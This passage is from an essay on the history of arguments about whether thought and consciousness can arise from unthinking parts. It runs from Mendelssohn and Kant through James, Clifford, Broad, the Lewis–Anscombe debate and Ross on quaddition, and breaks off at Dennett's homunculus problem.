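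He concludes that if a compound could think, its parts would also have to think. But if ideas were scattered among the parts, we could not remember or compare them, so something must bring them together. If that thing had parts, the same problem would arise, so in the end there must be a thinking thing without parts.

Mendelssohn is right about the colours. A television screen makes yellow out of tiny red and green dots, none of which is yellow. He is wrong about order. Stones arranged in an arch can hold up a roof, which they could not do in a heap, and the roof stays up whether or not anyone compares the stones.

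The mistake is easier to find in Mendelssohn's Hebrew treatise *The Soul*, which gives the argument in numbered steps. He says that we gain the concept of order only by comparing things, and concludes that relations do not come about outside a soul that compares. This does not follow, because although we find out that one mountain is higher than another by comparing them, it was already higher before anyone compared them.

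He could reply that an arch belongs under his second heading, because it holds up the roof through the weight and hardness of its stones. That is fair, but it means that organisation can have real effects without an observer. He would then have to show that thinking could not be such an effect, and his example of the colours does not show this. When he later says that hope and fear are "no change of place of little atoms", he is repeating Clarke's claim about motion.

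The argument is right on one point, that a property which exists only for an observer cannot explain how observers come to exist. Searle claims that whether a thing computes depends on an observer. If he is right, computing cannot be what makes a brain understand. Defenders of the computer model of the mind therefore need to say that the relevant organisation is in the brain whether or not anyone interprets it, as the arrangement of the stones is in the arch.

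Mendelssohn, like Plotinus, wanted the soul to have no parts because he thought nature could not destroy something without parts. Kant replied in 1787 that such a soul might still fade gradually, as a sound does. *Mendelssohn, Kant, and the Mereotopology of Immortality* defends a version of Mendelssohn's reasoning about permanence, but this version applies only to things that have no parts.

### Kant and the divided verse

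In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique* Norman Kemp Smith translated, examined the inference from the unity of thought to a thinker without parts. He called it the "Achilles" of arguments about the soul, since it was the strongest of them, and said that it seemed to withstand even the closest scrutiny. He gives the argument as follows:

1. What a composite thing does is made up of what its several parts do.
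2. So if a composite thing had a thought, each part would have only a part of the thought.
3. Parts of a thought that are in different beings do not make up a whole thought.
4. So only a thing without parts can think.

Kant illustrates the third premise with a line of verse. If each word is in the mind of a different person, nobody has the whole line in mind. (William James used much the same example in 1890.) A moving body is different, because its motion is the combined motion of its parts, and no part has to contain the whole motion.

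Kant thinks the whole proof rests on the claim that many ideas can form a single thought only in a subject that is absolutely one. In his view, this claim is not true by definition, because a thought made up of many ideas has a collective unity, which as far as definitions go could belong to several substances acting together, as the motion of a body does. He thinks we can't know the claim by any other kind of pure reasoning either. We also can't know it from experience, because we can't learn from experience that something must be so.

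Three clerks who each know one number can illustrate such a collective unity. The first passes her number to the second, who adds his own and passes on only the total. The third adds hers and announces the result. Together they have added three numbers, though none of them knew all three. People who each have only part of the information can therefore do one piece of work, but this does not show that the group had a thought, and someone who accepts Kant's example of the verse will say that it had none.

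Kant also explains why the argument is tempting. We cannot observe another being's thinking from outside, so we imagine a thinker by putting ourselves in its place. We then think of it as an "I", and an "I" cannot be divided. But this idea is simple only because "I" stands for a thinking thing and doesn't describe it. We can therefore have a simple idea of a thinker without knowing that the thinker is simple.

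Kant's diagnosis also applies to other versions of the argument. Plotinus had argued that only a single perceiver could bring together the parts of a face, Clarke that an individual power needs an individual being, and Mendelssohn that only a simple substance could unite our ideas. If Kant is right, none of them proved that the thinker has no parts, even if each was right that our thoughts are unified. Kant therefore concedes to the materialist that a composite thing might think.

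Kant does not concede that a composite of mindless parts might think. In the verse example, each person already has a word in mind, and the question is whether several people could share one thought. A naturalist's atoms have no words or ideas to contribute. Someone could accept everything he says about collective unity and still hold that each of the substances acting together must have some kind of mind.

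Kant also thought that bodies in space are only the way unknown things appear to us. He allowed that whatever appears to us as a body might in itself be what thinks, but he denied that size, shape and motion could explain its thinking, since these belong only to the appearance. In 1787 he wrote that neither materialism nor the doctrine of an immaterial soul can explain the thinking self. Both would require us to know what the self is apart from how it appears, which he believed nobody can know.

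## Evolution, mental atoms and emergent laws, 1870 to 1925

### Where mind could have entered

After Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, people had to ask when thinkers first appeared, as well as Kant's question of what a thinker must be like. If every living thing descends from earlier ones by small changes, our ancestry runs back through apes, fish and single cells, and probably to matter that was not alive. Darwin's theory implied that at some point in this ancestry, things without reason had produced rational beings, which Zeno had claimed was impossible. Nobody could identify that point.

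William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), explains why this troubled people who believed in evolution. The atoms that once drifted in a cloud of gas now form our brains, and the story of how they got there is only a story of atoms changing places. Some writers hoped to avoid the difficulty by supposing that the first consciousness was very faint. James compares them to a girl in a novel who excuses her illegitimate baby by saying that it is a very small one. The reasoning he describes is:

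1. Evolution only rearranges materials that existed from the start.
2. Consciousness, however faint, is something new and not a rearrangement of matter.
3. So if evolution accounts for everything, consciousness in some form must have existed from the start.

The second premise is close to step 2 of the general argument against naturalism, and the small steps of evolution do not support it. A gradual change can have a sudden result. James mentions that if we blow harder and harder into a tube, the note grows louder and then jumps an octave. Something new can also arrive so gradually that it has no first moment, as when a child becomes an adult. Understanding often seems to come in this way. A pupil may notice that the odd numbers she tries have even sums, then suspect that the leftover units matter, and only later see why. Consciousness is harder to think of in this way, because it seems that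 a creature must either feel something or feel nothing.

### Tyndall's spirals

In an 1868 address to the British Association, the Irish physicist John Tyndall argued that physics could in principle explain living bodies. He thought a mind like ours, only far more powerful, could deduce the chick from the egg, just as astronomers had deduced the existence of Neptune from disturbances in the path of Uranus. But he called the step from the physics of the brain to consciousness "unthinkable". If love always accompanied a right-handed spiral motion of molecules in the brain, and hate a left-handed one, he said, we could tell from someone's brain which they felt, but we would still not know why the right-handed spiral went with love.

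Tyndall admitted that physicists could not yet demonstrate why an electric current deflects a compass needle. He thought this case was different, because they could at least conceive of a mechanism connecting the two. Hume would have denied the difference, since he held that we never perceive a connection between any cause and its effect. Hume may be right about the most basic laws of nature. But physicists can now derive the needle's movement from general laws of electromagnetism, which also cover light and radio, whereas the spirals would still need a law of their own.

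Tyndall nevertheless believed that minds had evolved from matter. He claimed in an 1874 address, which James quotes, to see in matter "the promise and potency of every form and quality of life". James complains that writers like Tyndall leap over the gap they were the first to announce. The complaint is a little unfair, because two things can be connected even if nobody can follow the connection. Tyndall had also suggested that our descendants might have intellects able to follow what ours cannot.

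### Wallace's dilemma

Alfred Russel Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), quoted Tyndall's address and drew a conclusion that Tyndall had avoided. Wallace had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin and thought that it explained plants and animals, but not the human mind. His argument about consciousness was roughly this:

1. We cannot have "in the whole, what does not exist in any of the parts".
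2. So if single particles are unconscious, no combination of them is conscious, however complex it is.
3. We are conscious.
4. So either all matter is conscious, or consciousness is something distinct from matter.

Wallace contradicts his own first premise. Just before giving the argument, he praises Joseph Bayma, who had tried to derive the chemical properties of substances from points that only attract and repel. No such point is an acid, so Wallace already believed that a whole could have a property that none of its parts had.

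He also issued a challenge that does not depend on this premise. Anyone who thinks that matter produces consciousness, he said, should state exactly what properties matter has and show that consciousness necessarily results from arranging it in a certain way. This is a reasonable request, but nobody could then derive the properties of water from those of hydrogen and oxygen either, so the failure to meet it in 1870 was weak evidence that nobody ever would.

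Wallace's own solution was to argue that what we call matter is only force. The one force whose origin we know, he said, is our own will. Generalising from this single case, he concluded that the whole universe is probably the will of one or more higher intelligences.

He also argued that natural selection could not explain abstract reasoning, because it cannot give a species an ability before the ability is useful. People in societies without mathematics, he said, have brains almost as large as a mathematician's, so some higher intelligence must have prepared the human brain for later use. The argument depended on his false belief that the peoples he called "savages" needed hardly more thought than animals do. Hunter-gatherers speak languages as complex as any other, and they have to reason about tracks, poisons, seasons and one another's intentions. An ability that helped our ancestors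 do this could later have served for algebra, just as hands that once gripped branches can play a lyre.

### Clifford's mind-stuff

The English mathematician William Clifford held a view close to the other side of Wallace's dilemma, that all matter is conscious. In an 1874 lecture, *Body and Mind*, he argued that consciousness gets simpler from humans to cats to lower animals, and that nobody can point to where in the line of descent something entirely different from physical facts came in. He concluded that even an amoeba has something of the same nature as our consciousness, though inconceivably simple. Since living things arose from lifeless matter by continuous steps, he reasoned, something of this kind must accompany every motion of matter.

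Clifford developed this view in an 1878 essay, part of which Osvaldo Pessoa has translated into Portuguese as *Pamprotopsiquismo*. He called the elements of these facts "mind-stuff". He held that a moving molecule has a small piece of mind-stuff but no mind or consciousness. When molecules form the film on the underside of a jellyfish, their mind-stuff combines into the faint beginnings of feeling. In a vertebrate's brain it forms some kind of consciousness, and in a living human brain it forms a consciousness with intelligence and will.

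Clifford's theory is less opposed to naturalism than it sounds. He said that reason, intelligence and will are properties of a complex whose elements are not rational, intelligent or conscious. So he agreed with Lucretius and Collins that understanding can come from parts that do not understand, provided they combine in the right way. He thought only the ingredients of feeling had to exist from the start. But he also said that even the simplest feeling consists of elements nobody could feel. If so, the first feeling arose at some point in evolution from elements that were unfelt, which is the kind of sudden beginning Clifford wanted to avoid.

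Clifford's second argument does not mention evolution. When a man looks at a candle, a pattern in his brain corresponds to the candle point by point, and both are matter. The man's perception corresponds in the same way to whatever really exists outside him. Clifford infers that the perception and the outside reality are also made of the same stuff, so the outside reality is mind-stuff. This does not follow. In one of his own examples, a spoken sentence corresponds part by part to a written one, although one consists of sounds and the other of ink.

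The Spectator's *Mind* (1878) called Clifford's essay clever superstition. The reviewer objected that we feel nothing when someone cuts our hair, and that it would be just as reasonable to infer from this that matter has no necessary connection with mind as to infer from our sensitive nerves that all matter has one. Clifford could consistently answer that hair contains mind-stuff that does not belong to anyone's consciousness, but then no observation of hair or stones could ever count against his theory.

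### James's twelve men

James agreed that a thoroughgoing evolutionist needs something like mind-stuff, but he argued that it could not do what evolutionists wanted. He imagined twelve men, each told one word of a twelve-word sentence. Whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each thinks of his word, James wrote, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence."

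Kant had used a divided line of verse to examine an argument for a soul without parts. James used the divided sentence to argue against the theory that minds are made of smaller minds. If we pack a hundred feelings together, he says, each remains the feeling it was and knows nothing of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group arose, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The first hundred might be the signal for it to appear, by "a curious physical law", but nobody could deduce it from them.

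He bases this on a general claim about combination. Muscle fibres lift a weight together only because they pull on the same tendon. Water is only hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, H-O-H, and its new properties are the effects that the atoms in this position have on other substances and on our senses. His argument is then:

1. Things never combine by themselves. Their combination is either a joint effect on something else or a sum that exists only for an observer.
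2. A thought of a whole sentence exists for the person who thinks it, and not merely as an effect on something else or for an observer.
3. So thoughts of single words cannot by themselves combine into a thought of the sentence.

The example of the twelve men is as much a problem for material atoms as for mental ones. Each man already understands a word, which is far more than an atom does. If grouping the men does not produce an understanding of the sentence, we have even less reason to expect one from grouping particles that understand nothing. A materialist will reply that particles in a brain interact, whereas the twelve men do not. Clifford can say the same about mind-stuff, but if interaction turns many elements into one thought, he has to explain why the elements need to be mental at all.

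James's first premise is also open to doubt. Twelve people can sit in a circle without chairs, each on the knees of the person behind. The circle holds its own members up, whether or not anyone is watching. So things can combine to have an effect on one another without an outside object or observer. James could reply that the circle stays up because each person supports one other, but that a thought of a sentence does not consist of twelve people each thinking a word. The example therefore refutes his general claim about combination but does not explain how a group could have a thought.

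James based another objection on brain injuries. If damage cuts off the brain's hearing centre from the rest of the cortex, the words a person hears no longer connect with the person's other ideas. James thought that if bits of mind-stuff could fuse by themselves, they should be able to fuse across the cut. Clifford's theory offers an answer. He held that the laws connecting elements of mind-stuff correspond to the laws of physics, so a cut between two parts of the brain would be how a break in the mind-stuff appears to an observer.

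James concluded that a thought of many things is a single new fact accompanying the state of the brain as a whole. He did not decide whether the thought belongs to a soul. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he withdrew his objection and accepted that smaller consciousnesses can form larger ones. Present-day panpsychists still have to answer the objection, which they call the combination problem.

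### Two ways of combining causes

A group of British philosophers accepted special laws of the kind that James had called curious. They built on John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which distinguishes two ways causes can act together. In the first, which Mill called mechanical, the joint effect is the sum of the causes' separate effects. If a current alone would carry a boat three miles east in an hour, and rowing alone would take it four miles north, then together they take it to the same point it would have reached if they had acted in turn. In the second, which he called chemical, the joint effect is not such a sum. For example, hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, but water, which is made of both, puts a fire out.

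Mill's distinction does not separate weak emergence from strong. If we tie two equal strings end to end and hang a small weight from them, the weight takes about 1.4 times as long to swing back and forth as it would on one string, not twice as long, because the time increases with the square root of the length. The effect is not a sum, but anyone who knows the laws of motion can deduce it.

Samuel Alexander (1920) wrote that a quality such as redness belongs to a thing as mind belongs to living processes with a certain configuration. He thought we should accept such qualities with "natural piety", without expecting to learn why the configuration has them. This may be the right attitude to a basic law of nature, but Alexander needed a reason to think he had reached one, since a believer in immaterial souls could accept them with the same piety.

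### Broad's archangel

C. D. Broad gave the theory a precise form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). An emergent property in his sense follows laws, but nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other arrangements. His opponents, whom he calls mechanists, think that someone with this knowledge could deduce every property of a whole. They are right about clocks, because we can study springs and wheels in other machines and then work out how a clock will run. We could learn about an emergent property only by examining a whole of the kind that has it.

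Broad's best-known example is ammonia, whose molecules each consist of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Ammonia dissolves easily in water and turns red litmus paper blue, but neither nitrogen nor hydrogen does either. In 1925 no chemist could have deduced these properties from knowledge of the two elements and their other compounds. Broad thought such properties seemed emergent, but he allowed that a better theory of atoms might show otherwise.

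He was certain that the smell of ammonia could not be deduced from physical facts alone. He asks us to suppose that the mechanists are right about chemistry, and to imagine an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who can also perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what structure ammonia must have and predict the changes it would cause in the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that these changes would come with a smell, or what the smell would be like, unless someone told him or he smelled ammonia himself.

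### After quantum mechanics

Physicists created quantum mechanics, a better theory of atoms, in 1925 and 1926. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together. The law that governs the single electron in a hydrogen atom also governs the ten electrons in a molecule of ammonia. It explains why the molecule is a flattened pyramid, and why the nitrogen atom has a pair of electrons that do not bond it to any hydrogen atom. That pair can take a hydrogen nucleus from a water molecule, which makes the water alkaline and turns the litmus blue. Since physicists had learned the law from other atoms and molecules, the chemical properties of ammonia are not emergent in Broad's sense. Exact calculations are too hard for all but the simplest cases, so chemists rely on approximations, but they have not needed a special law for ammonia.

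Brian McLaughlin concluded in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) that Broad's theory was coherent, since matter might have exerted new forces whenever it was arranged in certain ways, but that scientific evidence had defeated it. Quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds without any such forces, which removed the emergentists' main examples.

This makes it harder to believe that a mind moves the body by a special force. Wallace had believed in a force of will, and pointed out that nobody had measured the forces in a living body accurately enough to rule out a tiny contribution from it. In *Body and Mind*, Clifford answered suggestions like this by saying that we also cannot see the far side of the moon, but that gives us no reason to think there is a sky-blue peacock on it with forty-five eyes in its tail. While chemistry seemed to need special forces, an emergentist could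 at least say that the brain would not be the only exception. Without them, the emergentist may have to say that understanding has no effect of its own on behaviour, which would mean that people would write out the proof about odd numbers in the same way whether or not they saw why it was true.

The success of quantum mechanics does not refute Broad's argument about smell, because he assumed for the sake of that argument that the mechanists were right about chemistry. He also granted that his archangel could predict what happens in the nose and the nerves, so later discoveries about the nose do not refute the argument either. In 1991, for example, Linda Buck and Richard Axel identified a large family of genes for smell receptors, which helped to explain how the nose tells substances apart.

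Kistler thinks the early emergentists were wrong to require that an emergent property have no explanation in terms of the parts. In his view, a property can be real, belong only to the whole, and still follow from a law of composition that more basic laws explain. This account fits the way ammonia turns litmus blue. It would also fit ammonia's smell if more basic laws implied a smell, but the laws that explain the litmus change do not cover smells.

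J. J. C. Smart objected in 1959 that a special law for smells would be strange, because the basic laws of science concern simple things and this one would connect a sensation with an arrangement of perhaps billions of nerve cells. He thought the sensation is a process in the brain. On this view, the archangel already knows about the smell and lacks only the way of thinking about it that comes from having smelled ammonia. Broad could ask why a brain process should give anyone this way of thinking.

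It is less clear what the archangel would miss about understanding. He could predict from the physics of a pupil's brain how she will explain, apply and defend the proof about odd numbers. If understanding consists only of this, he could deduce it as he deduces that the litmus will turn blue. A critic can reply that he can predict only the sounds and marks she will make from the physics, and that he needs his own understanding of numbers to recognise them as a proof.

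## Whether reasoning can be the effect of unreasoning causes, from 1947

### Haldane's doubt

If an archangel could predict from physics everything a pupil says in defence of a proof, it is unclear what her reasons contribute. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a similar worry to argue against materialism in *Possible Worlds* (1927). He wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he had no reason to think his beliefs were true, and so no reason to think his brain was made of atoms.

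Haldane was not a materialist at the time. In another essay in the book, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2016) has put online, he called it very probable that the universe resembles his own mind in certain respects. By 1940 he had become a materialist. In "Why I am a Materialist", an essay from that year included in his *Science and Life* (1968), he recalls that he had once been a materialist only in the laboratory. There he treated his body as a chemical system and correctly predicted that eating ammonium chloride would make it more acid. Outside the laboratory, he could not see what guaranteed that his thoughts were logical if they depended on chemistry.

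Reading Friedrich Engels and Lenin changed Haldane's mind, and so did recent science. He wrote that if we put an electrode on the part of a cat's brain that deals with hearing and feed the amplified current to a loudspeaker, we can hear what the cat hears. He concluded that a brain can contain an actual image of something outside it. This helps explain how perceptions can be accurate. But Haldane had also doubted whether his thoughts were logical, and a brain could copy the world accurately and still reason badly about it. In 1954 he explicitly withdrew his old argument in his article "I Repent an Error".

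### Lewis's rule about irrational causes

Haldane's remark owes much of its fame to C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, who quoted it in *Miracles* (1947). In the first edition, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) has also put online, Lewis compares two explanations of a man's belief that a dog is dangerous. Perhaps the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. Or perhaps the dog is black, and he has feared black dogs ever since one bit him in childhood. The muzzle and the messengers support his belief, but the childhood bite discredits it. Similarly, if we know that someone who sees snakes has delirium tremens, we don't look for the snakes. Lewis argues from such cases:

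1. A thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it.
2. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain every thought, since nature as a whole does not reason.
3. So if naturalism is true, every thought is worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

Lewis drew the line between nature and reason rather than between matter and mind, and allowed that pleasures, pains and mental images might belong entirely to nature. He said that even rational atoms would not help, because they would still compel him to believe things without proving anything to him. He concluded that human reason must depend on another reason, and ultimately on one that depends on nothing else. Zeno had also held that reason can come only from reason, but Lewis added the argument that a source without reason would discredit our thoughts.

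The example of the black dog does not support so general a rule. The bite discredits the man's belief because it would have made him afraid of any black dog, however gentle. A cause more closely related to whether the dog was dangerous might not discredit the belief.

### Anscombe's reply

On 2 February 1948 Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, criticised the argument in a paper to the Socratic Club at Oxford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* records that Lewis, the club's president, attended. She was not defending naturalism, which she thought nobody had good enough reason to hold.

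Anscombe objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Her examples of irrational causes, in a passage that Wayfarer quotes on an online philosophy forum, include passion, self-interest and obstinate loyalty to a party. We distrust beliefs with such causes because we know from experience that passion and self-interest often mislead people. The firing of a nerve cell is non-rational. It happens whether people reason well or badly, so knowing that it happened doesn't help us judge their reasoning.

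She also asked what Lewis could mean by "valid" beyond the explanation we would give of the difference between valid and invalid reasoning, a question quoted in Lewisiana.nl's *Notes to ‘What Lewis really did to Miracles’*. We can explain this difference with examples of good and bad arguments, and a naturalist can use the same examples.

Her third criticism was that a "why" question can have different meanings. Someone who asks why a pupil believes that 7 + 9 is even may want to know what caused the belief or what supports it. A description of the pupil's brain could explain how she came to believe it, while the proof about leftover units gives the grounds for it. The two answers are compatible, so a complete account of the causes does not weaken the grounds. Anscombe held that if someone has good reasons for a thought, and they are genuinely that person's reasons, the thought is rational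 whatever caused it.

She returned to Haldane's remark in a 1985 talk, which *The argument from reason* (2017), a post on the site Triablogue, quotes at length. Printing machinery wholly determines the marks in a printed book, she said, but nobody concludes that we have no reason to believe what the book says. A reader of the post objects that the machinery does not wholly determine the marks, because an author decided what it would print. This misses her point, which was only that we cannot infer from a thing's mechanical causes that it is false or unfounded. But it does identify a limit of the comparison. A book can contain a sound proof that nothing in the book understands, because somebody understood the proof before it was printed. If naturalism is true, nothing understood anything before there were brains, so brains have to do the understanding as well as the mechanical work.

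### Seeing that one thing supports another

Lewis conceded that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant, and rewrote most of the chapter for a paperback edition in 1960. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, counts twenty-five new paragraphs in place of ten old ones, and notes that "irrational" no longer appears in the chapter. The new version, Lewis's *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, starts by distinguishing two senses of "because". We can say that Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday, which gives a cause. We can also say that he must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, which gives a ground for thinking he is ill, though staying in bed did not make him ill.

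Where Anscombe had used this distinction to keep causes and grounds from competing, Lewis asked how grounds could ever make a difference. A belief is an event, so something must cause it. If earlier events are enough to produce it, he could not see how a lack of grounds could prevent it or how having grounds could help. He considered the suggestion that one thought causes another simply by being a ground for it. But then anyone who thought "This is glass" would immediately draw every conclusion that follows from it, and nobody does. So Lewis concluded that a thought can cause another in this way only when the thinker sees that it is a ground. His revised argument is roughly this:

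1. To reason is to accept a conclusion because one sees that something supports it.
2. So if a complete explanation of a belief leaves out any such insight, the person did not reach the belief by reasoning.
3. If naturalism is true, every belief has a complete explanation in terms of causes that include no such insight.
4. So if naturalism is true, nobody reasons.

This argument is much better because it does not depend on non-rational causes being misleading, and its first premise describes what the child who merely says "even" on cue lacks. It also gives a reason for step 2 of the general argument against naturalism, that no arrangement of parts without understanding can yield understanding.

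Lewis supports the second premise with an example from hearing. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I am not hearing anything. In the same way, he says, what we know must determine our act of knowing it. But when I do hear a bell, a scientist can also explain the ringing completely, by describing how the bell moved the air and the air moved my eardrum. I still heard something, because this explanation includes the bell. Lewis therefore has to show that a complete physical explanation of an inference would leave out the ground, as the explanation by a cold leaves out any bell.

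One reason to think it would is that a fact, such as that two leftover units make a pair, cannot shake anything the way a bell shakes the air. But this is as much a problem for Lewis as for the naturalist, because Lewis does not say how such a fact could act on an immaterial reason either.

Anscombe (1981), in *Metaphysics and Philosophy of Mind*, likewise called the revised chapter "much less slick" and more of a serious investigation, and thought it corresponded better to the real difficulty of the subject. She thought the criticisms in her own 1948 paper were just, but that the paper lacked any sense of how deep the problem was. She regretted that Lewis had not explored his crucial idea of an act of knowing determined only by the thing known. She also thought nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with the actual occurrence of the belief.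 She recalled the 1948 meeting as a sober discussion, though some of Lewis's friends remembered it as a humiliation for him.

### Reasons as causes

Victor Reppert, an American philosopher who defended Lewis's argument in a 2003 book, imagines a man who can argue skilfully for everything he believes. The man chooses his beliefs by rolling dice, and only afterwards works out the best arguments for them. His arguments may be excellent, but he does not believe anything because of them. Anscombe could say that they are not really his reasons. But the obvious explanation is that the dice produced his beliefs and the arguments did not, so it does matter what causes a belief.

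In *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017), Reppert finds Anscombe's separation of justification from causation implausible, and says that most naturalists today would reject it too, following Donald Davidson. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A woman who wants both bread and exercise may walk to the bakery only for the bread. On Davidson's view, wanting bread is her reason for going because it caused her to go.

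Smilde credits Reppert with distinguishing two ways to use the argument. Lewis had begun by threatening naturalists with the possibility that nobody's reasoning works. It is better, Reppert thinks, to take for granted that people reason and to ask what explains it. His case against naturalism then runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes accept a conclusion because of what their other thoughts mean.
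2. If naturalism is true, brain states cause what they do because of their physical properties, and never because of what they mean.
3. So naturalism is false.

A naturalist can reply that a brain state might be both a physical cause and someone's grasp of a reason. Pints with Jack (2023) describes a view of this kind held by the philosopher David Kyle Johnson, who thinks that if mental events are brain events, reasons can be the ultimate explanation of a thought even though naturalism is true. For comparison, a physicist can explain why a pond froze by describing molecules of hydrogen and oxygen without using the word "water", but the explanation is still about water. Likewise, an explanation of a belief in terms of nerve cells may include an insight without calling it one, which would defeat Lewis's third premise.

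Reppert's second premise is harder to answer. The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that a soprano's high note may shatter a glass and also be part of a meaningful word, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. If brain states are like the soprano's note, then my grasp of a reason may cause my conclusion, but not because it is a grasp of a reason.

One answer is that what our thoughts are about helps to explain why one thought leads to another, if Block is right that evolution and learning have matched the causal relations in our brains to relations of meaning. Nothing similar is true of the glass. This matching would explain how thoughts without any special force of their own could regularly lead to the conclusions they support, but it does not yet explain why a process that does this should amount to seeing that the conclusion follows.

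It is also not enough for the ground of a belief to cause the belief. Suppose that a pupil thinks about the leftover units, finds them so dull that she falls asleep, dreams that her teacher announces the theorem, and wakes up believing it. Her thought of the ground caused her belief, but she has no insight into why the theorem is true. Davidson recognised this difficulty with action. He said that a reason must cause what we do in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Lewis would say that the pupil did not see that the leftover units supported the theorem. Davidson's followers can agree with him on that and still disagree about whether seeing it could be a physical process.

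Lewis's answer also leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If the pupil needs a further thought, "If these premises are true, the conclusion is true", before she can draw the conclusion, she will need another to connect that thought with the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she must simply draw the conclusion. Seeing that something follows must therefore be partly an ability to move from one thought to another, which makes it easier to believe that a brain could do it. But a calculator also moves reliably from one state to another, so a naturalist still has to say which abilities of this kind count as understanding.

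### Ross on addition and quaddition

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the American philosopher James Ross argued that a calculator does not add, even though it gives the right answers. He relied on an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, an invented operation called "quus", or quaddition. Quaddition gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

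| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose that a machine has only ever worked with numbers below 57. Everything it has done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. We could test it with 68 and 57, and if it gave 125, we would know that it was not following Kripke's rule. But it might be following a similar rule that departs from addition only at some number too large for the machine to reach before it wears out. Every machine produces a limited number of answers, and infinitely many rules agree with all of them. Ross adds that even an endless series of answers would not settle the matter, since two rules can agree about all even numbers and differ about odd ones. His argument is:

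1. When we add, our thinking has the form of addition and not of any rule that conflicts with it.
2. No physical process has the form of one such rule to the exclusion of every other.
3. So when we add, our thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross says that machines only simulate addition, and add "the way puppets walk". He allows that human thinking may need a physical medium, such as speech. But he argues that thought cannot be a pattern of physical processes, because any sequence of physical states fits conflicting patterns equally well.

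For the first premise, he argues that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. This is true even of someone who makes mistakes, since adding badly is different from not adding. Similarly, an argument is valid only if no argument of the same form could have true premises and a false conclusion, so if our reasoning never had a definite form, none of it would be valid.

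Kripke had used quaddition for a different purpose. He imagined a sceptic who asks what makes it true that I meant addition rather than quaddition whenever I said "plus" in the past. My earlier calculations do not settle it, and neither does any picture or feeling I had at the time. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which one I meant. Ross accepts this reasoning for machines but not for people, because he thinks we are certain that we add.

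### Replies to Ross

An opponent could accept the sceptic's conclusion for people too, and say that we only simulate addition, just as a door only approximates a perfect rectangle. Ross replies that someone who denies that we add must have a definite idea of what adding is, and that having such an idea is already the kind of thinking in dispute. This defends the first premise persuasively, but it shows only that we can think about addition. It doesn't explain what makes us able to. A wholly physical creature that could think about addition would be just as entitled to be certain that it could.

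The sceptic's question also applies to an immaterial mind. If no picture, feeling or past calculation of mine settles whether I meant addition, calling my thinking immaterial does not help, because someone could still ask what about it excludes quaddition. Ross answers that the form of addition is wholly present in each act of adding, but this asserts that thought is determinate without explaining how. So his argument may show that physical accounts of thought leave something out, but it offers no alternative explanation.

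Another reply is that Ross confuses what we can find out with what is true. An observer who sees only a machine's answers cannot tell which rule it follows, but the machine's internal workings also matter. Ross himself imagines a fake adder that fetches each answer in an envelope from an address and hands it over unopened. It could give all the same answers as an adding machine without adding, and a mechanic could discover the difference by opening the case. Likewise, a machine following Kripke's rule would need some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and an ordinary adding machine has no such part.

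Ross insists that the problem remains however minutely we describe the mechanism. He says that even a falling body fits some conflicting rule as well as it fits the physicists' law for its fall. This is true if we consider only what actually happens, but many philosophers think that laws of nature also settle what would have happened in other circumstances. If they are right, the laws and the machine's construction together determine what the machine would do with any numbers we entered. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) defends Ross against critics including Peter Dillard and Robert Pasnau.

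The laws of mechanics do not settle which of the machine's answers would be mistakes. Suppose that a worn gear makes an adding machine give 5 for 68 and 57. We can explain this answer by the laws of mechanics as completely as we can explain a correct one, but those laws do not determine whether the machine has added badly or has successfully carried out some other operation. We call the answer a mistake because somebody built the machine to add, and that is a good reason in the case of a machine. But if naturalism is true, nobody built our brains for anything, so a naturalist needs another standard by which a brain that answers 5 has gone wrong.

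## Dividing understanding into tasks that need none, 1950 to 1991

### The little man in the head

When an adding machine gives 5 as the sum of 68 and 57, its owner can notice the mistake. A brain has no owner inside it to read the results, but explanations of the mind often assume one without saying so. If we explain seeing by saying that an image of the world forms in the brain, something must then look at that image. If a smaller viewer inside us looks at it as we look at a photograph, that viewer must have an inner image too, and a still smaller viewer to see it. Lucretius mocked a similar regress with his laughing atoms. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

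The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, states the difficulty as an argument that psychology is impossible:

1. To explain what people do, psychologists have to suppose that there are representations inside them, such as images, hypotheses or plans.
2. A representation represents something only to an interpreter.
3. An interpreter must already understand things.
4. So every explanation of understanding assumes an interpreter that understands, and the explanation goes in a circle or never ends.

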